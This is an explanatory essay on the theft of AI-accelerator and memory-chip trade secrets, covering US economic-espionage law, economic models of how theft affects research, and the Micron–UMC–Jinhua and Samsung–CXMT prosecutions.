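# Theft of AI chip designs and manufacturing secrets, and its effect on domestic chip development

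## What can be stolen from a chip maker, and why secrecy pays for research

Semiconductor companies depend on knowledge that their rivals lack about how to design processors with billions of transistors and manufacture them so that most of them work. Much of that knowledge is protected only as a trade secret, which is valuable business or technical information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law protects a trade secret for as long as it stays secret. Employees, competitors and hackers have all taken these secrets from chip firms. The victim of a theft is the firm or country that loses the secret, and the beneficiary is the one that receives it or that the thief meant to help. Governments care about both because they want domestic chip development, which is the design and manufacture of chips by firms within their own borders, whether the market or the state pays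 for it.

The most important chips at present are AI accelerators, processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. No single firm makes one from start to finish, so a thief could target several firms in several countries. Nvidia designs its chips in California, TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures them, and a firm such as South Korea's SK Hynix supplies the memory that sits beside the processor.

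### From the design to the finished package

An accelerator begins as an architecture, a plan of how many calculating units the chip will have, how they divide the work, and how data reaches them fast enough to keep them busy. Engineers write this plan in code. Software turns the code into a netlist, which lists every logic gate and the wires between them, and then into a layout, the drawing of each physical layer. All of this exists as files. US prosecutors' charges against a former Google engineer covered material from this stage, among other things.

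The design files also have to leave the company. Han, Shayan and colleagues (2023) point out in *FuncTeller* that rogue employees of an outside factory or testing house can copy the design, and that a buyer of the finished chip can take it apart and reconstruct the netlist. Designers have tried adding circuits that work only with a secret key, disguising one circuit as another, and splitting manufacture among factories so that no factory sees the whole design. An attacker who also has a working chip can defeat most of these defences. Han and colleagues attacked a stronger defence, which hides part of the design in a reprogrammable block, and recovered the hidden function with an average accuracy above 85%. However, their largest test circuit had 213,000 gates, and an accelerator is thousands of times bigger.

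The layout goes to a factory, or fab, where machines build up the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon (wafers). Each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, has a size for a name, such as 2 nanometres, although the number no longer measures any one feature. What makes a node work is its process recipe: the exact settings, materials and order of the steps, of which there are many hundreds. With the recipe goes a second body of secrets, the yield data. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and it drives the price:

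cost per working chip = cost of the wafer ÷ (chips on the wafer × yield)

If a wafer carries 60 large chips, a 40% yield gives 24 good ones. An 80% yield gives 48, so each good chip costs half as much. Records of which changes raised the yield, and which did nothing, can save a rival much expensive trial and error. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, its engineers moved from consolidating a baseline process to raising yield on the 2-nanometre node, while they were still setting up the baseline on A14, a later node.

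Chip makers buy most of their machines from outside suppliers. Worldwide sales of chip-making equipment reached $135 billion in 2025, according to SEMI, the equipment makers' association. Any customer with the money and the export licence can buy a machine. The supplier's secrets are the drawings, control software and calibration methods that a competitor would need to build one. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet scanners that print the finest patterns. Suppliers' engineers also work inside their customers' fabs, so they may see the customers' recipes as well.

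Memory makers also have secrets that can be stolen. DRAM is the standard working memory of computers, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips with wiring that runs vertically through them. An HBM maker's secrets include its DRAM recipe and its methods for thinning, stacking and bonding the chips without cracks or overheating. TSMC joins the finished stacks to the processor in a package it sells as CoWoS, which has its own manufacturing recipe. In 2025 the company extended part of its internal trade-secret programme from wafer manufacturing to advanced packaging.

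### Files and practice

A layout, a recipe table or a set of yield charts takes minutes to copy, and the owner still has the original, so the theft may go unnoticed. Using the copy is harder because two machines of the same model behave slightly differently, and engineers adjust the settings using judgement built up over years. Economists call this tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people gain through practice and documents do not fully convey.

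TSMC's first fab in Arizona suggests how much hands-on expertise matters. The company owned every document it needed but still delayed mass production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers with the expertise to install the equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), a report for US lawmakers, also records that TSMC wanted to bring in workers from Taiwan and that Arizona's building unions objected. TSMC therefore had an interest in blaming a shortage, and installing machines is a different skill from running a manufacturing process. Even so, if the owner of a process struggles to move it overseas, a thief with only the files should expect more difficulty.

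This is probably why so many thefts come with a job offer. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, describe a technical director at the US paint firm Valspar who downloaded its secrets to a thumb drive after accepting a vice-president's post at the Shanghai office of a Japanese competitor. Investigators arrested him before he could deliver them. Otherwise, his new employer would have got both the documents and a person who knew how to use them. Kao and Tadepalli consider the pattern typical of many cases.

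### Secrets, patents and the cost of research

A chip firm could patent its methods instead of keeping them secret. A patent gives the inventor an exclusive right for 20 years, but the inventor must publish the invention. According to the newspaper *Liberty Times*, cited by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce (2025), TSMC prefers secrecy because publication leaves a patented method open to copying, while a secret can escape imitation for as long as the company's internal controls hold.

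Process recipes also suit secrecy because patents on them are hard to enforce. A chip maker can buy a rival's chip, cut it open and look for a patented transistor shape. But the temperature of a furnace, or the order of two cleaning steps, leaves much less trace in the product, and the rival's fab is closed to visitors. Patenting such a step would reveal the method to competitors, and the owner would have little chance of catching them using it.

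TSMC describes patents and trade secrets as "dual tracks". It holds almost 79,000 patents, and the internal register it opened in 2013 contains 656,387 trade secrets, about eight for every patent. That ratio somewhat overstates the role of secrecy, because an examiner must approve each patent, while the register records what employees submit. TSMC has given its annual award for outstanding secrets to only 3,858 entries, or 0.6%.

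Secrecy is also more fragile than a patent. A patent survives when a competitor copies the method, and its owner can still sue anyone who uses it, but a trade secret loses its legal protection if it leaks widely enough to become common knowledge in the industry. The owner may recover damages from the thief but cannot stop everyone else from using the information.

Large research budgets depend on this protection. TSMC spent NT$246.4 billion (about US$8 billion) on research and development in 2025, which was 6.5% of its revenue and a fifth more than the year before. LaRocca (2026), writing for the American chip industry's trade association in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, reports that American chip companies together spent a record $76.8 billion on research and development, or 18% of their $425 billion in sales. Their share is higher largely because many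 American firms design chips but own no fabs, so research is their main expense, while a manufacturer puts most of its money into plant.

Spending on chip plants has risen quickly. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's US$100 billion bet*), up from the $52 billion to $56 billion it had given in April (Taiwan's Central News Agency, 2026, *台積電調升今年資本支出到600億至640億美元*). Tom's Hardware puts the cost of a single 2-nanometre fab module, with a capacity of about 20,000 wafers a month, at $25 billion to $35 billion. According to an analysis by the newsletter *Construction Physics*, cited by Quartz (2026), a fab cost about $4 million in the early 1970s and roughly $14 billion by 2015, and machines now make up 70% to 80% of the total.

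Stealing trade secrets can save a chip maker some of the cost of research, but not the cost of building a factory. The factory still depends on that research, because a $30 billion fab with a poor manufacturing recipe produces mostly scrap. A firm with a working recipe that its competitors lack can charge enough to cover both costs while its lead lasts, and it invests because it expects to do so.

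### What is not theft

Political arguments about stolen chip technology often lump theft together with other ways knowledge or goods cross a border. Reverse engineering, for example, is generally lawful under trade-secret law. A company may buy a rival's accelerator, take it apart and learn what it can, though copying what it finds may still infringe a patent.

Hiring a rival's staff is generally lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) quotes the Justice Department's view that people may profit from knowledge and skill they have lawfully developed. The department also argues that an employee who memorises a specific secret and carries it to a competitor can be as guilty as one who copies a file. The distinction between general skill and a memorised secret is hard to enforce in practice, and the department prefers cases with tangible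 evidence of copying. Kao and Tadepalli note that the American chemical industry caught up with the frontier in the nineteenth century by hiring German chemists, who brought trade secrets with them.

In a licensed transfer, the owner agrees to share its technology. TSMC has given its customers more than 58,000 technology files and around 4,000 design kits, because nobody can design chips for its fabs without them. A licensee that passes such material to an outsider may be stealing it.

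Governments can also demand technology as a condition of entering their market. Critics have long accused China of doing this through joint ventures. Because the foreign firm agrees to the transfer, even if under pressure, the complaint belongs more to trade policy than to criminal law, and Kao and Tadepalli leave such transfers out of their data on espionage.

Smuggling finished accelerators past export controls is a different offence from stealing designs or manufacturing secrets. The buyer gets computing power but doesn't learn how to make the chip unless someone reverse-engineers it. Smuggling may even weaken the case for developing a domestic substitute.

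### The two offences in US law

Until 1996 American victims of trade-secret theft relied mainly on civil lawsuits. Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act that October, partly because it worried that France was spying on American computer firms. The Justice Department's *Introduction to the Economic Espionage Act* describes the act's two provisions. Section 1831 of the federal criminal code covers theft for a foreign government, and section 1832 covers commercial theft, which is more common.

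The Justice Department's *Elements of the Offense Under 18 U.S.C. § 1831* says prosecutors must prove that the defendant took, obtained, destroyed or passed on information without the owner's permission, that the defendant knew it was proprietary, and that it was a trade secret. They must also prove that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one, or knew that the theft would do so. The department's *Elements of the Offense Under 18 U.S.C. § 1832* (1999) replaces this last element with three others and keeps the rest. The table shows the differences, with the commerce requirement as Congress has since reworded it.

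| | Section 1831: economic espionage | Section 1832: theft of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one | Anyone but the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Economic, strategic, tactical or reputational | Economic only |
| Harm to the owner | No proof needed | Defendant intended it or knew it would follow |
| Link to commerce | None | A product or service used, or meant for use, in interstate or foreign commerce |
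| Longest prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
| Highest standard fine for a person | $5 million | $250,000 |

In this strict sense, economic espionage is a narrow crime. The foreign body must have a substantial connection to its government, and a private chip company abroad does not qualify just because it is foreign. A theft that helps such a company falls under section 1832, even if its home country gains just as much. The Justice Department's *Economic Espionage* rules also require prosecutors to get approval from the head of its National Security Division before they bring a section 1831 case. Counts of section 1831 cases will therefore miss a good deal of theft that crosses borders. Kao and Tadepalli, like many economists, use "economic espionage" more loosely, for the theft of any proprietary economic information, including pricing plans.

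Neither section requires prosecutors to show that the owner lost money or that anyone used the secret, though both matter a great deal for chip development. Intent is enough, and a failed attempt carries the same penalties as a successful theft. A guilty verdict therefore shows that a person took something or tried to, and with what intent, but not necessarily what effect this had. Courts can also order that the secret be kept confidential during the trial, so the public record may not reveal how valuable it was.

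What happened afterwards in the two countries is a separate matter, and one side's loss need not match the other's gain. A company might cut its research after losing a recipe that the thief's new employer never gets to work. Or the recipe might advance a foreign factory by several years while the original owner, already a node ahead, carries on as before. We therefore need to ask both whether theft makes the victim's country develop fewer chips and whether it makes the beneficiary's country develop more of its own.

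## What economic theory predicts

The usual argument that theft discourages research goes back to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow argued that private firms spend less on research than would be best for society. Research is risky, and firms cannot insure against its failure, because insurance would leave them much less reason to succeed. Knowledge is also hard to own, because anyone who buys it can reproduce it at little or no cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. Appropriability is the degree to which an innovator keeps the profit from its own innovation. Arrow expected it to stay incomplete whatever the law did, because a firm reveals some of its knowledge by using it, and staff who change jobs take knowledge with them.

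Arrow's paper also argues that the efficient price for an existing method is zero, because a second factory can use it without anyone having to discover it again. A stolen recipe that works in another fab lowers costs there, and the first fab loses only its advantage. For the world as a whole, the main economic harm from theft is therefore the research that firms later decide not to do. The victim's country is also harmed because some of the profit moves abroad.

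### How a shorter lead changes the decision to invest

Suppose that a chip maker can develop a new manufacturing process for $10 billion and use it for eight years. It earns $4 billion a year during its lead time, the period in which it sells a product that no rival can match, and $1 billion a year after that. The income arrives at the end of each year, and the firm discounts it at 10%, so that $1.10 next year counts as $1 today. With a lead of L years the project is worth, in billions of dollars:

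value = −10 + (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + … + 1/1.1⁸) + 3 × (1/1.1 + … + 1/1.1ᴸ)

The firm earns $1 billion a year whether or not it keeps its lead, which comes to about $5.3 billion in total, and an extra $3 billion a year while the lead holds. It gains about $2.8 billion if the lead lasts three years and about $0.5 billion if it lasts two, but loses about $1.9 billion if it lasts only one.

Suppose theft would cut the lead from three years to one, and the firm puts the chance of theft at p. It should start the project only if (1 − p) × 2.80 − p × 1.94 is above zero, which means p must be below about 59%.

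The $10 billion project can tolerate a high risk of theft because it is profitable. If the same process cost $12.5 billion to develop, three years of lead time would leave a gain of only $0.3 billion, and a theft risk of a little over 6% would be enough to stop the project. Fear of theft should therefore stop marginal projects first, while the most profitable ones go ahead. The effect also depends on how much lead time the firm loses. If a theft took away one year instead of two, the $10 billion project would be worth doing even if the firm were certain of the theft.

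If the theft happens after the firm has spent the money, the firm keeps the fab open because it still earns $1 billion a year. The theft affects the next project, because the firm may now expect more thefts or lack the cash to invest. In the example, losing two years of lead time costs the firm $6 billion of income, and Arrow noted that industry pays for its investment largely out of its own earnings.

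### Why losing a lead can also spur research

Arrow also showed that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, since part of the new profit only replaces the old. For example, a leader that earns $4 billion a year might add $0.5 billion a year with a better process. If a rival had caught up and the firm earned $1 billion, it would add $3 billion a year by getting ahead again. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, call this stronger incentive to innovate the escape-competition effect.

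If a better manufacturing process costs $5 billion to develop and gives a three-year lead, it is worth about $1.2 billion to a firm already well ahead of its rivals, which will not invest, and about $7.5 billion to a firm level with a rival, which will. But if the second firm expects thieves to take the process after a year, its value falls to $2.7 billion, and that firm will not invest either.

Aghion and colleagues built a model around this contrast. Each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. Research raises a firm's chance of moving up a step. A follower can also draw level at a rate h by copying the leader, at no cost. If π is the leader's profit, and Δ is the extra profit from pulling ahead as a share of π, then the research of each level firm is

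n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

and the research of a follower is

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

where n is the rate at which research succeeds, in steps per period. The formulas ignore discounting. A leader does no research at all, because the model assumes that the follower automatically learns the leader's old technology whenever the leader moves on, so a second step would not widen the gap.

The table applies the formulas to a case like the one above, in which level firms earn a quarter of the leader's profit (Δ = 0.75). Each step doubles output per worker, so π = 0.5.

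| Rate of free copying (h) | Research by each level firm | Research by a follower | Share of time the rivals are level | Average research per firm | New steps at the frontier per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 21% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 42% | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 64% | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 85% | 0.16 | 0.31 |

Easier copying reduces every firm's research, whatever its position. Yet the industry progresses fastest at a moderate rate of copying, because rivals are technologically level more of the time and followers waste less effort rediscovering what the leader knows. When copying is very easy, progress is slower than with no copying. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, got a similar result in a version of the model where a lead can grow to any length. A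 little imitation almost always raised growth, but growth fell to zero as imitation became ever easier.

In these models, copying is beneficial largely because leading firms otherwise do little or no research. TSMC's research budget is still growing even though it leads its industry, so the benefit of threatening a leader's position is probably smaller in practice. The models also count an advance by either firm as progress. If the firms are in different countries, the industry could advance faster while the victim's country does less research.

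Theft should therefore encourage research in some conditions and discourage it in others. A firm that loses its lead in a single theft, and does not expect another, should do more research. In the model, its research rises from zero when it leads to 0.87 when it is level with its rival. A firm that expects thieves to take each new process soon after it works should do less. The effect also depends on the product. A maker of leading-edge processors can pull ahead again, because a new node is never far off and customers pay well for it. In older nodes and standard memory, buyers care mostly about price, so a firm that is level with a rival has fewer ways to get ahead. Government subsidies to the firm that benefits from the theft can discourage research further, since a rival that sells below cost reduces the reward for regaining the lead.

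Aghion, Bloom and colleagues also tested their theory on 311 British listed companies between 1973 and 1994. Innovation, measured by patents and how often later patents cited them, rose with competition up to a point and then fell. That supports the idea of two opposing forces, but the study covered ordinary competition, where a company does not have to worry that its next invention will leak as well.

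### What is particular to chips

The worked example treats lead time as the firm's only protection, which is nearly true of chip makers. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of American business how firms protect the returns on their innovations. Executives in most industries did not rate patents among the important methods; the main exception was drugs. The paper also cites earlier work on semiconductors, which found that firms profited mainly by being first and by moving down the learning curve ahead of others.

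Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, repeated the survey in 1994, asking managers of 1,478 laboratories for what share of recent innovations each method of protection had worked. Semiconductor firms stressed secrecy and lead time for new products, and secrecy for new processes. They also took out patents, but firms in industries like theirs often used patents to force rivals into negotiations.

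The survey answers are managers' opinions, and they are old. The 1994 survey also counted innovations without weighting them by value, so a method that protected one invention in ten might have protected most of the profit. Still, the answers fit TSMC's present preference for secrecy. For a manufacturing process, secrecy and lead time are largely the same protection, because the lead lasts until rivals work out the process. Theft removes both, and the firm has few patents on the process to fall back on.

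Levin and colleagues warn against concluding that tighter protection always brings more innovation. In the chip industry of the 1950s and 1960s, for example, they say strong intellectual property rights might have prevented rapid progress, because each firm built on the others' advances. An American firm of that time could lose an idea to a neighbour and gain another back, but a victim of one-way theft gets nothing in return.

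Chip making is also peculiar for its learning curve, in which unit costs fall as a firm makes more chips, chiefly because yield rises. As much as 90% of output may be faulty early in a chip's life, and under 10% later. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of DRAM using quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, and inferred costs from prices and market shares. Costs fell by about 20% each time a firm's experience doubled, where experience means its own past output plus about 30% of everyone else's. That percentage was no lower for foreign firms than for domestic ones.

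Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips of some type, half of them at one leading firm. The leader's experience is 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 65. A newcomer that has made none starts at 0.3 × 100 = 30, so its unit cost is about 28% above the leader's. If stolen yield records raise the weight on the leader's output from 0.3 to 0.5, the newcomer's experience becomes 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 40, and the gap shrinks to about 17%. The 0.5 is a guess, but at any plausible value the newcomer gains something and the leader keeps a good part of its advantage.

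*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024; February 2026 version) provides evidence closer to AI chips, using the prices chip designers paid contract factories between 2004 and 2019. The estimated learning rate is 22%, with a margin of error from 16% to 28%. A factory learned about seven times as much from a unit of its own output as from one made abroad with the same technology. But the rest of the world makes so much more than any one factory that foreign experience probably contributes more in total. The evidence for learning from foreign output comes largely from the low prices at which latecomers enter the market, and Goldberg and colleagues accept that early subsidies could produce the same pattern.

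Neither study can show how the knowledge spreads. It may spread, for example, through equipment suppliers that serve several chip makers, customers that order from several countries, licences or hired engineers. Their estimates would also include any theft. Latecomers usually start fast, so a fast start is weak evidence of theft.

Studies disagree on whether experience with one generation of chips helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found that it did in only two of the seven DRAM generations they studied, and only weakly. For contract chip factories, Goldberg and colleagues estimate that making a unit with another technology adds 18% as much useful experience as making one with the same technology. A stolen recipe loses its value along with its generation unless enough experience carries over to give the thief a start on the next one.

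Firms price low early on to gain experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that the typical price in Taiwan would be about 9% higher if firms ignored the future value of learning. The income they forgo is an investment, and a firm that expects rivals to steal the resulting know-how has less reason to make it.

Some manufacturing knowledge is harder to steal than this suggests. According to Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, yields improve through engineers' deliberate efforts, not production volume alone. Some of what the engineers learn applies only to their own plant, and the company loses that knowledge even when it moves a process to another of its factories.

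### What the beneficiary does with the secret

The same arithmetic shows why a latecomer might want to steal. If it spent $10 billion to match the leader's process and then earned $1 billion a year for eight years, it would lose about $4.7 billion at a 10 percent discount rate, so no private firm would try. If stolen documents cut the development cost to $3 billion, the latecomer would gain about $2.3 billion, and its country would have a factory it would otherwise lack.

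It is less clear whether the country would also do more research, since stolen secrets can substitute for research. In the model above, a follower's own effort falls from 0.46 to 0.06 as copying gets easier, because it can expect to copy the next step. The thief may also hurt honest firms in its own country. A domestic rival that paid to develop its own process has to compete with one that did not, and may give up.

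Wesley Cohen, who also worked on the 1994 survey, and Daniel Levinthal argued in papers of 1989 and 1990 that a firm can use outside knowledge only if it has absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise what is valuable, understand it and apply it. A firm gets this ability largely by doing its own research, so outside knowledge can complement that research. On this view, a furnace setting is worth most to engineers who know why someone chose it, and the prospect of useful leaks gives a firm a reason to hire such engineers. The model above leaves this out because it assumes that copying is free.

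Stolen secrets seem more likely to substitute for domestic research when the recipient is far behind and the technology is stable, because the recipient can then buy the same machines and follow the instructions. Absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge, should matter more near the frontier, where manufacturing recipes change quickly and a fab that cannot get the same machines has to rework much of the recipe.

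A country may still depend on foreign technology after copying it successfully. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, but countries acquired it mainly through investment, joint research and licensing, in which the owner helps the recipient make the technology work. A thief gets neither this help nor updates when the process changes.

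Economists have also modelled countries that protect foreign inventions weakly. In Elhanan Helpman's *Innovation, Imitation, and Intellectual Property Rights* (1993), a rich "North" invents products and a poor "South" copies them and takes over their production at lower wages. Tighter protection in the South raises innovation at first, because northern inventors keep their profits for longer. Later it lowers innovation, because the North needs more workers to make old products and has fewer left for research. The South ends up worse off, and so does the North if copying was already slow. Aghion, Harris and colleagues cite this work among several models that do not, in general, support the view that easier imitation slows innovation.

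Helpman's model fits chips only loosely. In the model, the North gains from copying because workers whose production moves to the South go into research. A chip maker that has just lost its margin to a copier may not be able to pay them. The model also assumes that the South invents nothing, but China has large chip firms with their own research budgets and secrets, which weak protection exposes to rivals at home.

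### Predictions that data could test

If discouragement is stronger, victims should cut research relative to similar firms after a successful theft, with the largest cuts where the theft shortened their lead most or where thefts keep happening. If escape is stronger, they should increase research, especially if they had been furthest ahead. A failed attempt should cause neither change, because the rival has learned nothing, although a frightened firm might still cut back. Failed thefts are therefore a useful check on whether victims were already in decline. Using this check, Kao and Tadepalli report a fall in victims' research, which they interpret as a sign that discouragement dominates.

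Lower research spending would not by itself prove that theft had slowed innovation, so researchers need to look at results as well. In the table, average research per firm falls by almost a quarter between the first row and the second, while the industry advances faster.

The harm caused by fear of theft is harder to measure than the harm caused by theft itself. An event study compares firms that suffered a theft with similar firms that did not, before and after the theft. If every chip maker already holds back some projects because it expects to lose secrets, the comparison will miss that part of the damage because it affects both groups.

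If stolen secrets substitute for a firm's own research, its output should rise while its research stays flat or falls. The theory of absorptive capacity, which holds that firms need their own expertise to use outside knowledge, predicts that research and output will rise together, mainly in firms that already had capable engineers. Learning-curve theory predicts that the firm receiving the secrets will start with higher yields than its own experience can explain, though still lower than the victim's. This advantage should fade at the next chip generation unless the firm's engineers have learned enough to develop that generation themselves.

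## Court cases on memory chips: Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix

In 2015 no Chinese company could make advanced DRAM, and manufacturers in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan kept their methods secret. China's government had made domestic DRAM a national priority, and two companies founded in 2016, Fujian Jinhua and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), set out to supply it. American prosecutors accused Jinhua of obtaining secrets stolen from Micron, the only US-based DRAM maker. Korean prosecutors say CXMT built its process on secrets from Samsung. Jinhua's DRAM effort stalled, while CXMT became China's largest DRAM producer.

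### Micron's files and UMC's contract with Jinhua

Jinhua had state money but no DRAM technology. In the first half of 2016 it agreed with United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, that UMC would develop a DRAM process. Jinhua would provide the factory, buy the equipment and pay UMC as the work progressed, and the two companies would own the result jointly. UMC made logic chips, which process data, and had no advanced DRAM technology. Stephen Chen, who helped negotiate the contract for UMC, had been president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary until July 2015.

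Chen recruited two Micron engineers, Ho Chien-ting and Wang Yung-ming. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation*, alleges that Ho brought Micron files with him in late 2015 and had saved some to his UMC laptop by December. Wang stayed at Micron until April 2016, passing information to Ho. In his last weeks he copied more than 900 files to USB drives and a Google account, then ran a clean-up program on his laptop to hide the copying. He told Micron that he was joining his family's business, signed a declaration that he had kept nothing, and went straight to UMC.

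The prosecutors listed eight trade secrets. Three were process documents of 233, 302 and 360 pages, each describing how to manufacture a generation of DRAM from start to finish, including Micron's most advanced. Two spreadsheets gave the settings for implantation, the step that fires atoms into the silicon to adjust the transistors. Another file contained design rules, such as the distances that keep parts of a chip from interfering with each other. A 260-page document explained why Micron had changed particular steps between generations, which a latecomer would otherwise have to work out for itself. The eighth secret was the whole process, as the combined files revealed it.

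UMC later admitted some of this. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*, a press release from October 2020, UMC's IT department found Micron's material on Ho's computer. Chen then approved two off-network laptops so that staff could read the files without IT noticing. Wang used the design-rules file to adjust UMC's own rules. When Taiwanese investigators raided UMC in February 2017, the two engineers asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives and a laptop. Investigators recovered only one of the off-network laptops, and someone had wiped the other. Chen became president of Jinhua the same month.

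The indictment also alleges that UMC and Jinhua filed five patents and another application containing information from Micron's process documents, with Ho as an inventor. The filings would have exposed the secrets to every other chip maker. Prosecutors dropped the patent allegations against UMC when it pleaded guilty.

### UMC's plea and the Taiwanese judgments

UMC pleaded guilty on 28 October 2020 to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret, under the section of the law on commercial theft. In return, prosecutors dropped the economic espionage charges. UMC paid a $60 million fine, accepted three years' probation and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua. The fine was the second largest in an American criminal trade-secret case at the time.

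UMC (2020) blamed employees who had broken company rules without the knowledge of top management. It said the secret concerned older technology that manufacturers around the world had been using for years. It also said that it had worked to remove unauthorised information from the new process before giving the first version to Jinhua in September 2018, and that it had never passed on Micron's secrets. The indictment, however, alleges that Chen told a recruiting fair in California in October 2016 that UMC had already transferred the design technology.

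A Taiwanese court had already tried UMC over the same events. In June 2020, the district court in Taichung found that one engineer had disclosed parts of a single trade secret to colleagues at UMC, and it fined the company about $3.5 million. Prosecutors had also asked the court to make UMC hand over $700 million, but it refused because it saw no evidence that UMC had used the secret or given it to Jinhua. Four months later, UMC admitted that the engineer had put figures from the file into a draft of its design rules. This seems to conflict with the court's finding, unless the court meant use in the finished process.

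UMC settled with Micron in November 2021 for an undisclosed sum, according to Law360, a legal news service. Two months later, a Taiwanese appeal court replaced the Taichung judgment. It sentenced Ho to one year and Wang to six months, both suspended, according to *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022), a summary by the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO. The court also acquitted a UMC executive and cut UMC's fine to NT$20 million, or about US$700,000. Micron had dropped the complaints it could and did not oppose leniency.

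### Why the judge acquitted Jinhua

Jinhua was tried in San Francisco in 2023 before a judge, without a jury. Prosecutors argued that three Jinhua executives had conspired to steal Micron's technology. According to Law360's *USA v. United Microelectronics Corporation et al*, Jinhua's chair testified by video from China that the company would never use stolen secrets. Under cross-examination, the chair could not explain how an outside auditor had confirmed that Jinhua's technology contained no stolen secrets.

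Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua of all charges on 27 February 2024. She ruled orally, and the one-page written order does not substantively discuss her reasons, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). Her main conclusion was that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated the Micron data it had allegedly received through UMC, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*.

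The prosecution therefore failed to prove the link between the two companies, and UMC's guilty plea helped least on that point. UMC had admitted receiving a Micron secret but denied passing one on. Chesney may have given this denial little weight, but it meant that a company cooperating with the government disputed a central part of the prosecution's case.

An acquittal means the evidence left a reasonable doubt. The criminal court did not have to decide whether Jinhua's process was free of Micron's secrets. The civil courts will not decide it either, because Micron had reached what it called a global settlement with Jinhua and the two companies had dropped all their lawsuits. Chen, Ho and Wang never presented a defence to an American jury. They failed to attend a hearing in June 2020, and a magistrate judge authorised warrants for their arrest.

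### Samsung's recipe and CXMT

Korean prosecutors give a fuller account of the CXMT case, though courts have tested only parts of it. Diep Anh (2025), in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*, reports their statement of December 2025, which identifies the main suspects only as A and B. A was a researcher in Samsung's DRAM department who wanted its Process Recipe Plan, a document listing about 600 manufacturing steps with the equipment and settings for each. Believing that Samsung would notice copied files or photographs, A wrote the steps out by hand in a company notebook. The notebook went to B, a former Samsung director who became CXMT's head of development.

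According to the prosecutors, the two suspects set up front companies, moved offices often and recruited more engineers, including people who had run into trouble at Samsung. B pretended to work for a Chinese fertiliser plant to get around Samsung's non-compete agreement and avoid the attention of Korean intelligence. Prosecutors compared CXMT's material with Samsung's and found a 98.2% match. If that figure stands up at trial, it is strong evidence of copying, but it doesn't show how closely CXMT's factory followed the document once engineers began adjusting the settings to their own machines.

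Courts have convicted several people over the leak of Samsung's 18nm DRAM technology to CXMT. DIGITIMES's *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT* reports that in February 2025 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced a former senior manager named Kim to seven years in prison and fined him 200 million won (about $139,000). An employee of a partner company received more than two years. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison* reports that in April 2026 a court gave a former Samsung engineer named Jeon seven years for obtaining the 600-step recipe, which he had supplied to CXMT for $2 million. The Taiwanese engineers who took Micron's files received suspended sentences of a year or less.

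Prosecutors indicted ten more people in December 2025, five of them in custody. Some held senior posts at CXMT, and one, named Yang, led the second phase of its development project, according to DIGITIMES. The person identified as A has lived in China for nearly ten years, despite an Interpol notice and a cancelled Korean passport. A therefore appears not to be Jeon, although both cases concern the same recipe.

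Jeon testified in August 2026, in a criminal case over the leak, that CXMT's chief executive and chief technology officer had tried from the beginning to develop DRAM by stealing Samsung's recipe, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*, which cites the Korean newspaper *Maeil Business*. He also said the company had no research facilities when it was founded and did not intend to develop the technology itself.

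Jeon moved to CXMT around 2016 after 28 years at Samsung, so he was in a position to see whether it had laboratories. He could know what its executives intended only from what they said and did. He also has a reason to blame them, since his own part looks smaller if the theft was company policy. Still, a matching document cannot settle whether CXMT planned to acquire the secrets or simply accepted what its recruits brought, and Jeon said under oath that it planned to. If he is right, the stolen recipe replaced research at the start, although his testimony is weak evidence about the research CXMT did later.

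CXMT also drew on expertise from outside Samsung. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that CXMT's head of future-technology assessment previously worked at Micron, SanDisk and the equipment maker Applied Materials, and that CXMT hired heavily in Taiwan. Such hiring is generally lawful.

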